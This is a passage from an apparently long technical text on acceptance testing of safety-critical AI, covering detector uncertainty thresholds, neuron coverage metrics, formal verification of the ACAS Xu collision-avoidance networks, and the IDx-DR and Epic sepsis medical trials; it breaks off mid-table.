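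AUROC improved greatly from nuScenes to KITTI, but the target was not met on KITTI. Uncertainty values were generally lower there, so the same threshold accepted about 25% of the wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

### Meeting the limit by rejecting most cars

Where a transferred threshold did meet the 1% limit, it accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so the vehicle's planning software would never receive the other 71% or more. The detectors made too many errors to meet the limit without also rejecting most of their correct detections. The change of condition mattered less, since even thresholds chosen in the same condition accepted a median of no more than 33%.

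A system can meet the target by accepting almost nothing. If it accepts a detection in only one of every 200 frames, the false acceptance proportion can't exceed 0.5%, even if every accepted detection is wrong. One threshold that was moved from KITTI to nuScenes met the target this way.

The detectors also missed many cars before any threshold was applied. On nuScenes, they found only 40% of the cars that human annotators had marked, partly because Patel and Jung trained them for about half as long as usual. If the system then kept 29% of those detected cars, the planning software would receive about one in nine of the marked cars. Patel and Jung therefore want a second target for the share of real cars that reach the planning software.

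Developers could also choose a separate threshold for each condition. This is easy for distance, which the detector already estimates, but for weather the car needs a rain sensor, whose errors then become part of the risk. A single threshold that passes in every condition avoids this problem but rejects more correct detections of nearby cars.

### Frames or recordings?

All these results wrongly treat frames as independent, so Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with each continuous recording as one unit. The number of tests giving a definite answer fell from 168 of 240 to five. All five were on nuScenes and showed that a threshold met the exploratory limit of 10%. No test gave a definite answer for any of the three actual targets.

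The datasets are too small to support a limit of 1%. For each condition, that limit requires at least 299 recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, and more if any recording contains an accepted wrong detection. The validation data have 150 recordings from nuScenes and 45 from KITTI. Only 24 of the nuScenes recordings were made in daylight rain, which leaves at most 12 for choosing a threshold. Even if none of those 12 contained an accepted wrong detection, they could not support a limit below about 22%.

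The failures found by counting frames are still a reason for caution. Random division puts frames from the same recording into both parts, which might have caused the failures. But when Patel and Jung kept each recording in one part and still counted frames, the transfers that had failed in at least four of the five divisions did so again. The random division therefore probably didn't cause the failures, though frames from the same recording are still not independent. The result for rain is a good reason to collect more data, and engineers should not rely on the threshold in rain in the meantime.

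The 667 recordings must come from separate occasions, which is harder to achieve than collecting enough footage. At 20 seconds each, the typical length in nuScenes, they would take less than four hours to record. But even different nuScenes recordings may share a vehicle, a day and the weather.

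## Neuron coverage: measuring tests inside the network

Testing on more recordings does not show whether the tests exercise everything a network has learned. For ordinary programs, testers address this problem by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. If a braking program has a separate branch for wet roads and no test runs it, coverage stays below 100% and the testers can see which lines were missed.

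A neural network has almost no such branches. Its code multiplies numbers by weights, adds the results and repeats this for each layer, whatever the image contains. The same lines of code run for a pedestrian in dark clothes as for one in reflective strips. The network's behaviour depends on the weights, which come from training rather than from a programmer.

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, including image classifiers, steering networks and malware detectors. Code coverage was 100% for every network. They proposed measuring the share of neurons covered instead, where neurons are the small computing units that make up each layer. The same ten inputs covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, depending on the network. They took this as proof that neuron coverage is the better measure. The result shows that high neuron coverage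 is harder to reach, but a lower score is useful only if inputs that cover the remaining neurons reveal faults.

### When a neuron counts as covered

A neuron combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a single output. Pei and colleagues count it as covered if its output exceeds a chosen activation value, *t*, in at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* in at least one test) / (all neurons)

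(The formula in the paper has "for all" tests, which would make coverage fall as testers add tests. The description of the experiments has "at least one".)

Suppose a network has one layer of four neurons, and the test suite consists of two images. The outputs are invented:

| Neuron | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With *t* = 0, every neuron exceeds *t* at least once, so coverage is 100%. With *t* = 0.5, only A and C do, so coverage is 50%. The network, its answers and the images are the same in both cases. Under a rule requiring 80% coverage, this test suite would pass with *t* = 0 and fail with *t* = 0.5.

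The effect is much larger in real networks. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the coverage of suites of 100 ordinary test images at four values of *t*. For DenseNet121, an image classifier with 563,210 neurons, coverage was 96% at *t* = 0, 13% at 0.2, 1.2% at 0.5 and 0.16% at 0.75. They describe the choice of *t* as an open issue in the early research.

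Both teams also scale the outputs so that the lowest in each layer becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Whether a neuron counts as covered therefore depends on the other neurons in its layer. A single neuron with a very large output can push the scaled outputs of all the others below *t*.

### Finer measures

The 2020 technical report from ISO/IEC on testing AI-based systems fixes the activation value for neuron coverage at zero and defines several other measures. Three of them can be tried on the four-neuron network:

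| Measure | A neuron counts if, over all the tests, | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | its output exceeds 0 at least once | 100% |
| Threshold coverage, set at 0.5 | its output exceeds 0.5 at least once | 50% |
| Sign change coverage | its output is positive in one test and zero or negative in another | 50% (B and C) |
| Value change coverage, set at 0.25 | its output changes by more than 0.25 between tests | 75% (all but D) |

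Sign-sign coverage requires tests to show, for each neuron, that changing its sign flips exactly one neuron in the next layer and leaves the signs of the others unchanged. This resembles a rule for the most critical aircraft software, where tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sign-sign coverage is more demanding because it measures a neuron's effect on the rest of the network.

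The first two measures record only whether a neuron was ever active. Value change coverage requires a difference between tests, which seems more informative, but it needs another arbitrary setting.

### How few inputs it takes

*DeepXplore* is also the name of the tool that Pei and colleagues built to raise coverage. It needs at least two networks trained for the same task:

1. It starts from a seed, an input that all the networks classify the same way.
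2. It picks one network and alters the input step by step, so that this network becomes less confident in the shared answer while the others stay confident.
3. The same steps also try to raise the output of a neuron that no test has covered yet.
4. It stops when the networks disagree, which suggests that at least one of them is wrong.

Nobody has to label the altered images, which is a great practical advantage. The tool found thousands of disagreements. In one, a steering network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right into a guardrail when the image was slightly darker.

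Running on a laptop, the tool reached 100% neuron coverage from 6 to 35 seeds, usually in under a minute and always in under four. These figures exclude some layers of the image and steering networks, whose neurons were very hard to activate. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100% coverage, and reports that unusual inputs still revealed new behaviour after coverage was complete. High neuron coverage is therefore not enough to justify approving a steering network.

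A higher activation value makes full coverage harder to reach, but the uncovered neurons are then difficult to interpret. At *t* = 0.75, the full set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered only 58% of the neurons in the smallest digit network that Pei and colleagues tested, leaving 22 of 52 uncovered. The network still classified 98.3% of the images correctly. A programmer can see from an unexecuted line of code which condition to test, but an uncovered neuron usually has no such plain meaning, and it may never need to exceed 0.75 for the network to work.

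Pei and colleagues also ran their tool three times with step 3 and three times without it, from 2,000 seeds. Step 3 raised coverage by only a little over one percentage point. It made the altered images 7% to 30% more different from their seeds, measured by pixel differences, but the tool found 12% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues reply that many disagreements have the same cause, so variety matters more than the count. That's reasonable, but a larger change to an image doesn't necessarily expose a different kind of mistake.

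### 2,095 test suites

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested directly whether higher coverage makes a better test suite. Four of their eight networks recognise handwritten digits, two classify small colour photographs and two steer a car. They altered images with two standard adversarial attacks, which search for small changes that make a network answer wrongly, and added a term to each attack to increase the number of active neurons. By varying this term's strength and other settings, they produced 2,095 suites of 100 images each.

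They then calculated how coverage correlated with three properties of the suites, and called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7:

| Property of the suite | Strong positive correlations, out of 64 | Negative correlations, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images the network gets wrong | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the images look, by two automatic scores | 1 | 44 |
| How evenly the network's answers spread over the classes | 3 | 21 |

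The activation value could even change the sign of the correlation between coverage and errors. For a ten-layer digit network under one of the attacks, the correlation was −0.67 at *t* = 0 and 0.76 at *t* = 0.2.

The result in the third row occurs because images of the digit 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage is to make every image look more like an 8. One experiment started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and raised coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as 8s.

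Neuron coverage also ignores combinations of neurons. Suppose one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture containing both gives 100% coverage, even if no test shows a stop sign alone. Four neurons that can each be on or off have 16 possible patterns, but one test with all four on gives full coverage. Lists of road conditions have the same weakness if testers check each value separately. Pairwise testing helps there, but with half a million neurons, there are about 500 billion ways to set a pair on or off.

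The experiments are strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal when generating tests, but weaker evidence about how well it describes tests collected on the road. The added term competes with the attack, and as its weight rose from zero to the maximum, the average share of successful attacks fell from 65% to 35%. This trade-off may explain some of the negative correlations. The count of errors also treats 60 images that fail for one reason the same as 60 that fail for different reasons. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't call the measure useless, and they stress that they found a lack of correlation, not a cause.

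*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that coverage-guided tools probably found so many errors because of their adversarial search, since inputs that fool a network exist almost everywhere one looks for them. The *DeepXplore* comparison is consistent with this, since the tool found more disagreements when it ignored coverage. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) found coverage-guided generation less effective than attacks that simply follow the network's gradients, according to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*.

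### Better measures of the same kind?

Defenders of internal coverage can reply that the idea is sound but that counting single neurons is too crude. A result from Pei and colleagues offers some support. In a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 46. Activity inside the network therefore gives some information about the kind of input.

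One improvement is to drop the activation value. Neural Coverage (NLC), introduced in 2023, measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together. For a layer of *m* neurons, it adds up the absolute values of all the variances and covariances and divides by *m*², then sums the results over all layers to get the score. Its developers reported that it outperformed earlier measures.

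Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when testers add tests. Suppose a neuron outputs +10 on one test and −10 on another, so the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although no test was removed. The developers of NLC had proposed updating the score only when it rises, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. After all four tests, the recorded variance is 100 if the +10 and −10 tests ran first, but 62.5 if the +5 and −5 tests did. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

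NLC also has no maximum, so developers cannot say that a suite has reached 80% of it or use it to decide when to stop testing. Older measures avoid both problems because a neuron, once covered, stays covered. Developers must therefore choose between a percentage that depends on an arbitrary setting and a score that needs no such setting but cannot easily serve as an acceptance threshold. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure that never falls may be possible, though it might take a lot of computation. They accept that NLC can still help tools search for new tests.

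Surprise adequacy instead compares the pattern of activity that a test input causes with the patterns from the training data. The larger the distance, the more surprising the input. Surprise coverage measures how well the tests span the range from familiar to very unfamiliar inputs. This seems more useful to a tester, because it can pick out the images that most need a human label. SMIRK's safety cage, which often rejected the road worker, did something similar while the car was driving. A network can still be wrong about a familiar scene, so low surprise does not guarantee a correct output.

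*Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) measures coverage outside the network, because testers of a complete vehicle often have no access to its networks or training data. It describes each simulated driving test by the features that best separate failures from passes, places the tests on a two-dimensional map, and measures the area they occupy. This area correlated strongly with the number of failures found. The result is promising, but some of the correlation may come from the method itself, which uses test outcomes to draw the map. A team also has to run many tests before it can use the map.

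### Language models

There is little evidence about neuron coverage in large language models. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (October 2026) calls the use of these measures on such models "largely unexplored". It uses the familiar basic definition, in which a neuron counts as activated if any of its outputs reaches a chosen value.

That definition probably makes high coverage too easy to reach with text. A language model processes a prompt as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each neuron produces an output for every token. Suppose a neuron reaches the activation value on 1% of tokens. If tokens were independent, a 300-token prompt would have a 95% chance of covering it, which is the rule of three with an activation in place of a failure. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real figure would differ, but a few long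 documents on mixed subjects could probably cover most neurons and still show very little about whether the model refuses a dangerous request.

### What ISO/IEC says now

The 2020 technical report has been under periodic review since October 2025. The following month, ISO and IEC published a newer specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025). It tells testers to identify what could go wrong, judge how likely and serious it is, and choose tests and coverage measures to deal with it. The specification has a clause on specialist coverage measures, but its 46 defined terms no longer include neuron coverage or any of the variants above.

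It also separates testing the code from testing the model. Techniques based on program structure belong mainly to unit testing, where they address "code-level elements" rather than the model as a whole. Model testing is a separate level that checks whether the model performs acceptably in its intended use. This division is sensible, and it means that anyone who wants to rely on neuron coverage has to name the risk that an uncovered neuron represents.

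A third part of the series covers methods that complement testing, including simulation and formal methods. Formal methods use mathematical proof to establish that a system has a required property. ISO/IEC sent this part back to the committee as a final draft in October 2025.

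## Aircraft collision avoidance: proof over every input

Tests can only sample a system's inputs, whether testers measure coverage in miles, scenarios or neurons. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, so it might replace sampling. A well-known attempt at such a proof concerns ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes too close.

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems meant to replace the collision-avoidance system that large airliners must carry. Its developers precomputed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the table was too large for existing avionics, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. An early prototype has 45 small networks that together take up less than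 3 MB.

Engineers had tested earlier versions of aircraft collision avoidance systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If the systems had never failed, the rule of three would put their failure rate below 1 in 500,000 for encounters like those simulated. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wanted to rule out failures entirely.

### From seven measurements to one advisory

Each network receives five measurements: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it appears, its heading relative to the unmanned aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses which network to use based on two other values: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine.

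The network scores each of five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

### Splitting a network into linear pieces

Each network has 300 hidden neurons. Each neuron passes its weighted sum through a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron is therefore either active or inactive, and linear in both states. Once a solver fixes the state of every neuron, the whole network becomes a linear function, and a standard algorithm can check whether any input breaks the property.

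Take a toy network with one input, *x*, between −1 and 1. Unit A calculates ReLU(*x*), unit B calculates ReLU(−*x*), and the output is A + B. To prove that the output never exceeds 1.2, a solver could work as follows:

1. It looks for a counterexample, an *x* that gives an output above 1.2.
2. It calculates bounds. A and B each lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2, which does not settle the question.
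3. It splits on A. If A is active, *x* is at least 0, so B must be zero. The output is *x*, which is at most 1.
4. If A is inactive, *x* is at most 0, so the output is −*x*, which is again at most 1.
5. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every *x* in the range.

Two units have four combinations of states, but here one split also determined B's state. In the worst case the solver must split on every unit, and each additional unit doubles the number of cases. For 300 units that is 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

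Their solver, Reluplex, temporarily allows a mismatch between a unit's input and output, tries to repair it, and splits the unit only after five repairs. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units often made it unnecessary to split the others.

### Proved, violated or undecided

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked each on between one and 45 networks:

| Property | What must hold | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
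|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: the advisory is not "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly: the advisory is not "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9, 10 | A particular advisory in a particular region | 4 | 0 | 0 |
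| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 41 proofs of property 1 took 110 hours in total. Solvers have since become far faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Judging by the order of the results, property 1 holds for all 45 networks, and one tool proved it in under three seconds per network.

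Finding a violation is often more useful than proving a property, because the solver returns an input that causes the violation. For property 8, this input confirmed that the network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had also shown, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour behind the 35 violations of property 2, by contrast, was later judged acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory and may therefore continue a turn when the intruder is far away. This explanation is plausible, but it means that people changed the verdict after seeing the result. They had to judge whether the property was worth requiring, which a solver can't do.

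### Where does the 1,500 come from?

Property 1 applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (17 km) away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the unmanned aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more (faster than sound at sea level). In these cases, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500.

Katz and colleagues give no reason for choosing 1,500. The scores approximate values in an optimised table, so the number is not a distance or a probability of collision. They also do not connect it to a tolerable rate of needless turns, whereas Pai connected a miss rate to a failure allowance for the airport sign detector.

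The property also doesn't specify which advisory the network should give. If "clear" scores 1,400 and "strong left" scores 1,300, the network passes but advises a needless strong turn. If "clear" scores 1,600 and every other advisory scores 2,000, the network gives the right advice but fails.

Both properties cover the same region, so the results for property 2 show that this matters in practice. Katz and colleagues counted at least 31 networks that satisfied property 1 but violated property 2. Each of these networks has inputs for which "clear" scores below 1,500 and is still the worst of the five advisories.

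The boundaries of the region look just as arbitrary. The limits on speed select exactly the top 5% of the range in property 7 for the unmanned aircraft and the bottom 5% for the intruder. Someone probably chose round fractions of the input range, and the oddly precise distance may have been chosen the same way.

A solver could find the tightest limit by repeating the proof with lower and lower values. That limit would describe the network more accurately than 1,500, but it still wouldn't show what score is safe. A better property would require "clear" to have the lowest score wherever a turn is unnecessary, as properties 6 and 10 do in their regions.

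### Properties nobody wrote

"Every input" means every input in the region that the property covers. Katz and colleagues checked 40 of the 45 networks against only properties 1 to 4, whose regions together fill about one five-thousandth of the input ranges in property 7. Volume is a crude measure, because some situations matter far more than others, but the checks on these 40 networks left out most of that space.

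Property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching head-on, but it covers only distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and closing speeds of at least 1,940 feet per second. Under those conditions, the aircraft would meet in less than a second, and even an immediate strong turn would move the unmanned aircraft only about 7 metres sideways in that time. The advisory matters much more at a distance of 20,000 feet, where none of the first four properties applies.

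Property 4 requires the two headings to be exactly equal, so a difference of a thousandth of a degree falls outside the proof.

Checking new properties can still reveal new failures. The 2026 competition added 50 "monotonic" problems for the ACAS Xu networks, and the tools found a violation in every one. The name suggests that a score should only rise, or only fall, as some input increases. Ladner and colleagues do not yet describe the property, however, so it is unclear how serious the violations are.

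Bensalem and colleagues warn that deriving safety specifications for a learned component can be hard. For ACAS Xu, engineers can at least describe situations in feet and degrees, but nobody can write a comparable formula that covers every image containing a pedestrian.

### A safe advisory can lead to an unsafe encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but a collision develops over many seconds. When the aircraft turns, the distance and angles change, and a different one of the 45 networks may produce the next advisory.

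*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses this whole loop and finds it unsafe. In one encounter, the intruder approaches from almost directly behind. Over 11 seconds, advice from four different networks changes from weak right turns to strong ones, while the distance between the aircraft shrinks from about 4,200 to 1,800 feet. Proofs about individual networks cannot rule out such a sequence, even if each turn looks reasonable by itself.

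Katz and colleagues recognised this gap and suggested combining their method with an analysis of whether following the advisories avoids collisions. The 2022 result applies only to the early prototype ACAS Xu networks.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Many solvers reason about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, while computers round the result of each calculation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives an example in which, with a common number format and rounding downwards, 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>53</sup> equals 0 but 2<sup>53</sup> − 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 equals 1. Two programs running the same network can therefore get different outputs if they add the numbers in a different order.

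Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such differences to defeat proofs about image classifiers. The solver had to prove that no small change to an image would alter the network's answer. The attack had three steps:

1. They darkened an image until the solver could only just prove the property.
2. They used the solver to find the allowed change that brought the network closest to a different answer.
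3. They added tiny random changes to the resulting image until rounding errors tipped the network over.

Jia and Rinard found images that contradicted the solver's results for each of five ways of running the network. They conclude that solvers must account for rounding in both their own calculations and the network's, or developers should use networks that calculate with whole numbers.

Reluplex also rounds. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues say that this does not guarantee a correct result. Of the 36 networks they tested on property 2, Reluplex found violations in 35 and proved the property for one. The 2026 competition seems to contradict one of those violations, because the property holds for at least two of the 36 networks, again judging by the order of the results. Rounding may be the reason, or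 the competition may define the input region slightly differently.

For ACAS Xu, rounding errors matter mainly when two advisories have almost the same score, and then both are probably about equally good. Properties that nobody wrote down and long encounters seem more dangerous. Rounding is a bigger concern when an attacker can choose the inputs.

Solvers can also contain ordinary bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In the long term, they aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

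### How large a network can solvers handle?

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The largest network listed for 2026 is VGGNet16, an image classifier about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. It has been a competition problem since 2022, so solvers were already aiming at this size before 2025. These are some of the 2026 results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN:

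| Network | Parameters | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all violations |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are tiny compared with VGGNet16, but their calculations are harder to bound. The properties being proved also differ in scope. An ACAS Xu property can cover every direction from which an intruder might come. For VGGNet16, the solver proved only that slight changes to some or all pixels of particular images would not alter the network's answer, which does not cover other photographs of the same objects.

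Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems. The results cannot show whether the proofs were correct, because the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples.

### Covering the whole operating domain

EASA, the European aviation regulator, expects test data to cover the whole operational design domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to demonstrate this coverage and tries it on VerticalCAS, a related system that advises aircraft to climb or descend.

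The method divides each input into bins, such as 30-foot steps in relative altitude and one-second steps in time, which gives 55,296,000 combinations. Ignoring the previous advisory and assuming that the intruder flies level reduces these to 192,000. The method then removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically or are too far apart to collide in the time left. With 10 seconds left, for example, the aircraft can close at most 533 feet, so the method drops encounters with altitude differences above about 633 feet.

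That leaves 76,416 combinations. A database of 1.97 million records from earlier simulations covered only 2,001 of them, or 2.6%. Those simulations were not designed for coverage, but the result shows that a large number of records does not guarantee a wide range of situations. The method also lists every missing combination, so engineers know which scenarios to run next.

Stefani and colleagues' claim that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination seems too strong. The previous advisory strongly affected the ACAS Xu networks, and real intruders climb and descend. Aircraft moving apart may also become dangerous if the system wrongly tells one to reverse.

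A bin counts as covered once it contains one test, whatever the system does in that test. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. A solver could prove a property for every point in the bin. At two seconds per bin, roughly what the fastest tools needed for property 1, checking all 76,416 bins would take about 42 hours. Engineers would first have to specify which advisories are acceptable in each bin.

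## Medical AI: sensitivity floors, alarm cut-offs and "appropriate" accuracy

Nobody explained why an ACAS Xu network may score "clear of conflict" at up to 1,500. But the developers of IDx-DR, a system that looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, set their pass marks before their trial began and discussed them with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By contrast, hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic sepsis model, which warns staff about a life-threatening response to infection, before outside researchers had tested it adequately.

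Both systems sort patients into two groups, so two metrics matter most. Sensitivity, the medical name for recall, is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag.

### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina, and more than 24,000 Americans a year lose some or all of their sight to it. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides, without a specialist checking its answer, whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy.

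Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 adults at ten primary care clinics in 2017. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but a contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end. The camera operators had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same patients, and three expert readers graded them by majority vote.

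This was a demanding comparison, because the experts saw more than twice as much of the retina as the software did. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, where experts graded the same images that the software analysed. In the clinics, sensitivity was ten points lower:

| | Correct results | Estimate (95% interval) | Stated floor | Value the trial had to rule out |
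|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | 85% | 75% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) | 82.5% | 77.5% |

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, making it the first AI system in any field of medicine that could diagnose without a clinician interpreting the result.

### Which floor did it beat?

Both estimates exceeded the stated floors, but the formal statistical test used the lower values in the last column. The trial had to show, with a 2.5% risk of error for each metric, that the true sensitivity was above 75% and the true specificity above 77.5%. Detecting the disease in about 161 (81%) of the 198 patients who had it would have been enough to meet the sensitivity requirement.

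Showing that the true sensitivity was above 85% would have required an observed sensitivity of about 90%, and the lower end of the actual confidence interval is 81.8%. Specificity passes on either reading because its whole interval is above 82.5%.

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, attributes the floors partly to "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". The number of patients a company can enrol limits what a trial can prove, but it has no bearing on how many missed cases are tolerable. Abràmoff and colleagues offer a more useful comparison with three earlier studies, in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. The 75% floor is just above the best of these figures, although the researchers don't connect them.

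AEYE-DS, a rival system for the same task, had different floors: a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. It could therefore miss slightly more patients but had to raise fewer false alarms. It reached 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity. A missed case does the same harm whichever company made the software, so at least one pair of floors must have been based on something other than harm.

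The FDA also argued that the disease progresses slowly, so later screenings could find what the first one missed. This depends on whether errors in successive screenings are independent. In a separate study, operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, and the software gave the same result every time for 23 of them. This suggests that repeating the test on the same day would usually repeat the mistake. A year later the disease may be easier to see, and IDx-DR found 37 of the 38 patients whose disease already threatened their sight. Many patients do not return for later screenings, however, and the FDA's argument is good only for those who do.

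### Who was in the trial

The trial enrolled people without symptoms or a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It excluded anyone with lasting blurred vision, previous laser treatment of the retina or any of several known eye diseases. These limits match the approved use. Abràmoff and colleagues do not explain how they chose the ten clinics.

Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar, because they needed enough patients with the disease to measure sensitivity. Of the 319 participants recruited this way, 32% had more than mild disease, compared with 19% of the other 500. The researchers corrected specificity, but not sensitivity, for this change. Sicker patients might be easier to diagnose, though they found no significant effect of blood sugar on sensitivity.

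The results also leave out 73 of the 892 people who completed the procedures. The experts' grading was incomplete for 40 of them. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the stated floor but still high enough to pass the formal test. The software could not analyse the images of the other 33, ten of whom had the disease. Clinics must retest or refer such patients, so counting those ten as missed would be too harsh.

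Measured sensitivity also depends on the experts' grading scale. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. The first result would be above the 85% floor, but the second would be below even the 75% floor.

Later versions of IDx-DR were tested in different ways. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the manufacturer compared its 2022 version with the earlier one using data from the original trial, and reported a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. Reusing the data makes the versions easy to compare, but it adds no new clinics or patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the test of a version with a cheaper handheld camera, for which the company recruited new patients at eight clinics in 2023.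 *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using IDx-DR.

### The same test on 1,000 patients

Sensitivity and specificity don't tell a patient how likely a positive result is to be right. That share, the positive predictive value, also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, close to the IDx-DR results, and screens 1,000 people:

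| People with the disease | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of flagged people who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 209 | 31 | 68 | 75% |
| 70 | 61 | 9 | 84 | 42% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 88 | 16% |

The first row has roughly the disease frequency of the IDx-DR trial. In the last row, the system is exactly as good at telling ill people from healthy ones, but five out of six alarms are false because far more of the people tested are healthy.

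A floor for sensitivity and specificity therefore does not determine what share of alarms are false. In the trial, 73% of the patients whom IDx-DR flagged had the disease. Among patients like those recruited without regard to blood sugar, the figure would be about 69%. False alarms from IDx-DR do limited harm, because people with diabetes should have their eyes examined every year anyway. In a hospital ward, false alarms take up time that nurses and doctors need for other patients.

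### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

The first sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Hospitals chose the score at which the model raised an alert. This cut-off is a decision threshold rather than an acceptance threshold.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC, the probability that it scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without, was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64). Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

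With the cut-off at 6, the results for every 1,000 hospital stays were:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
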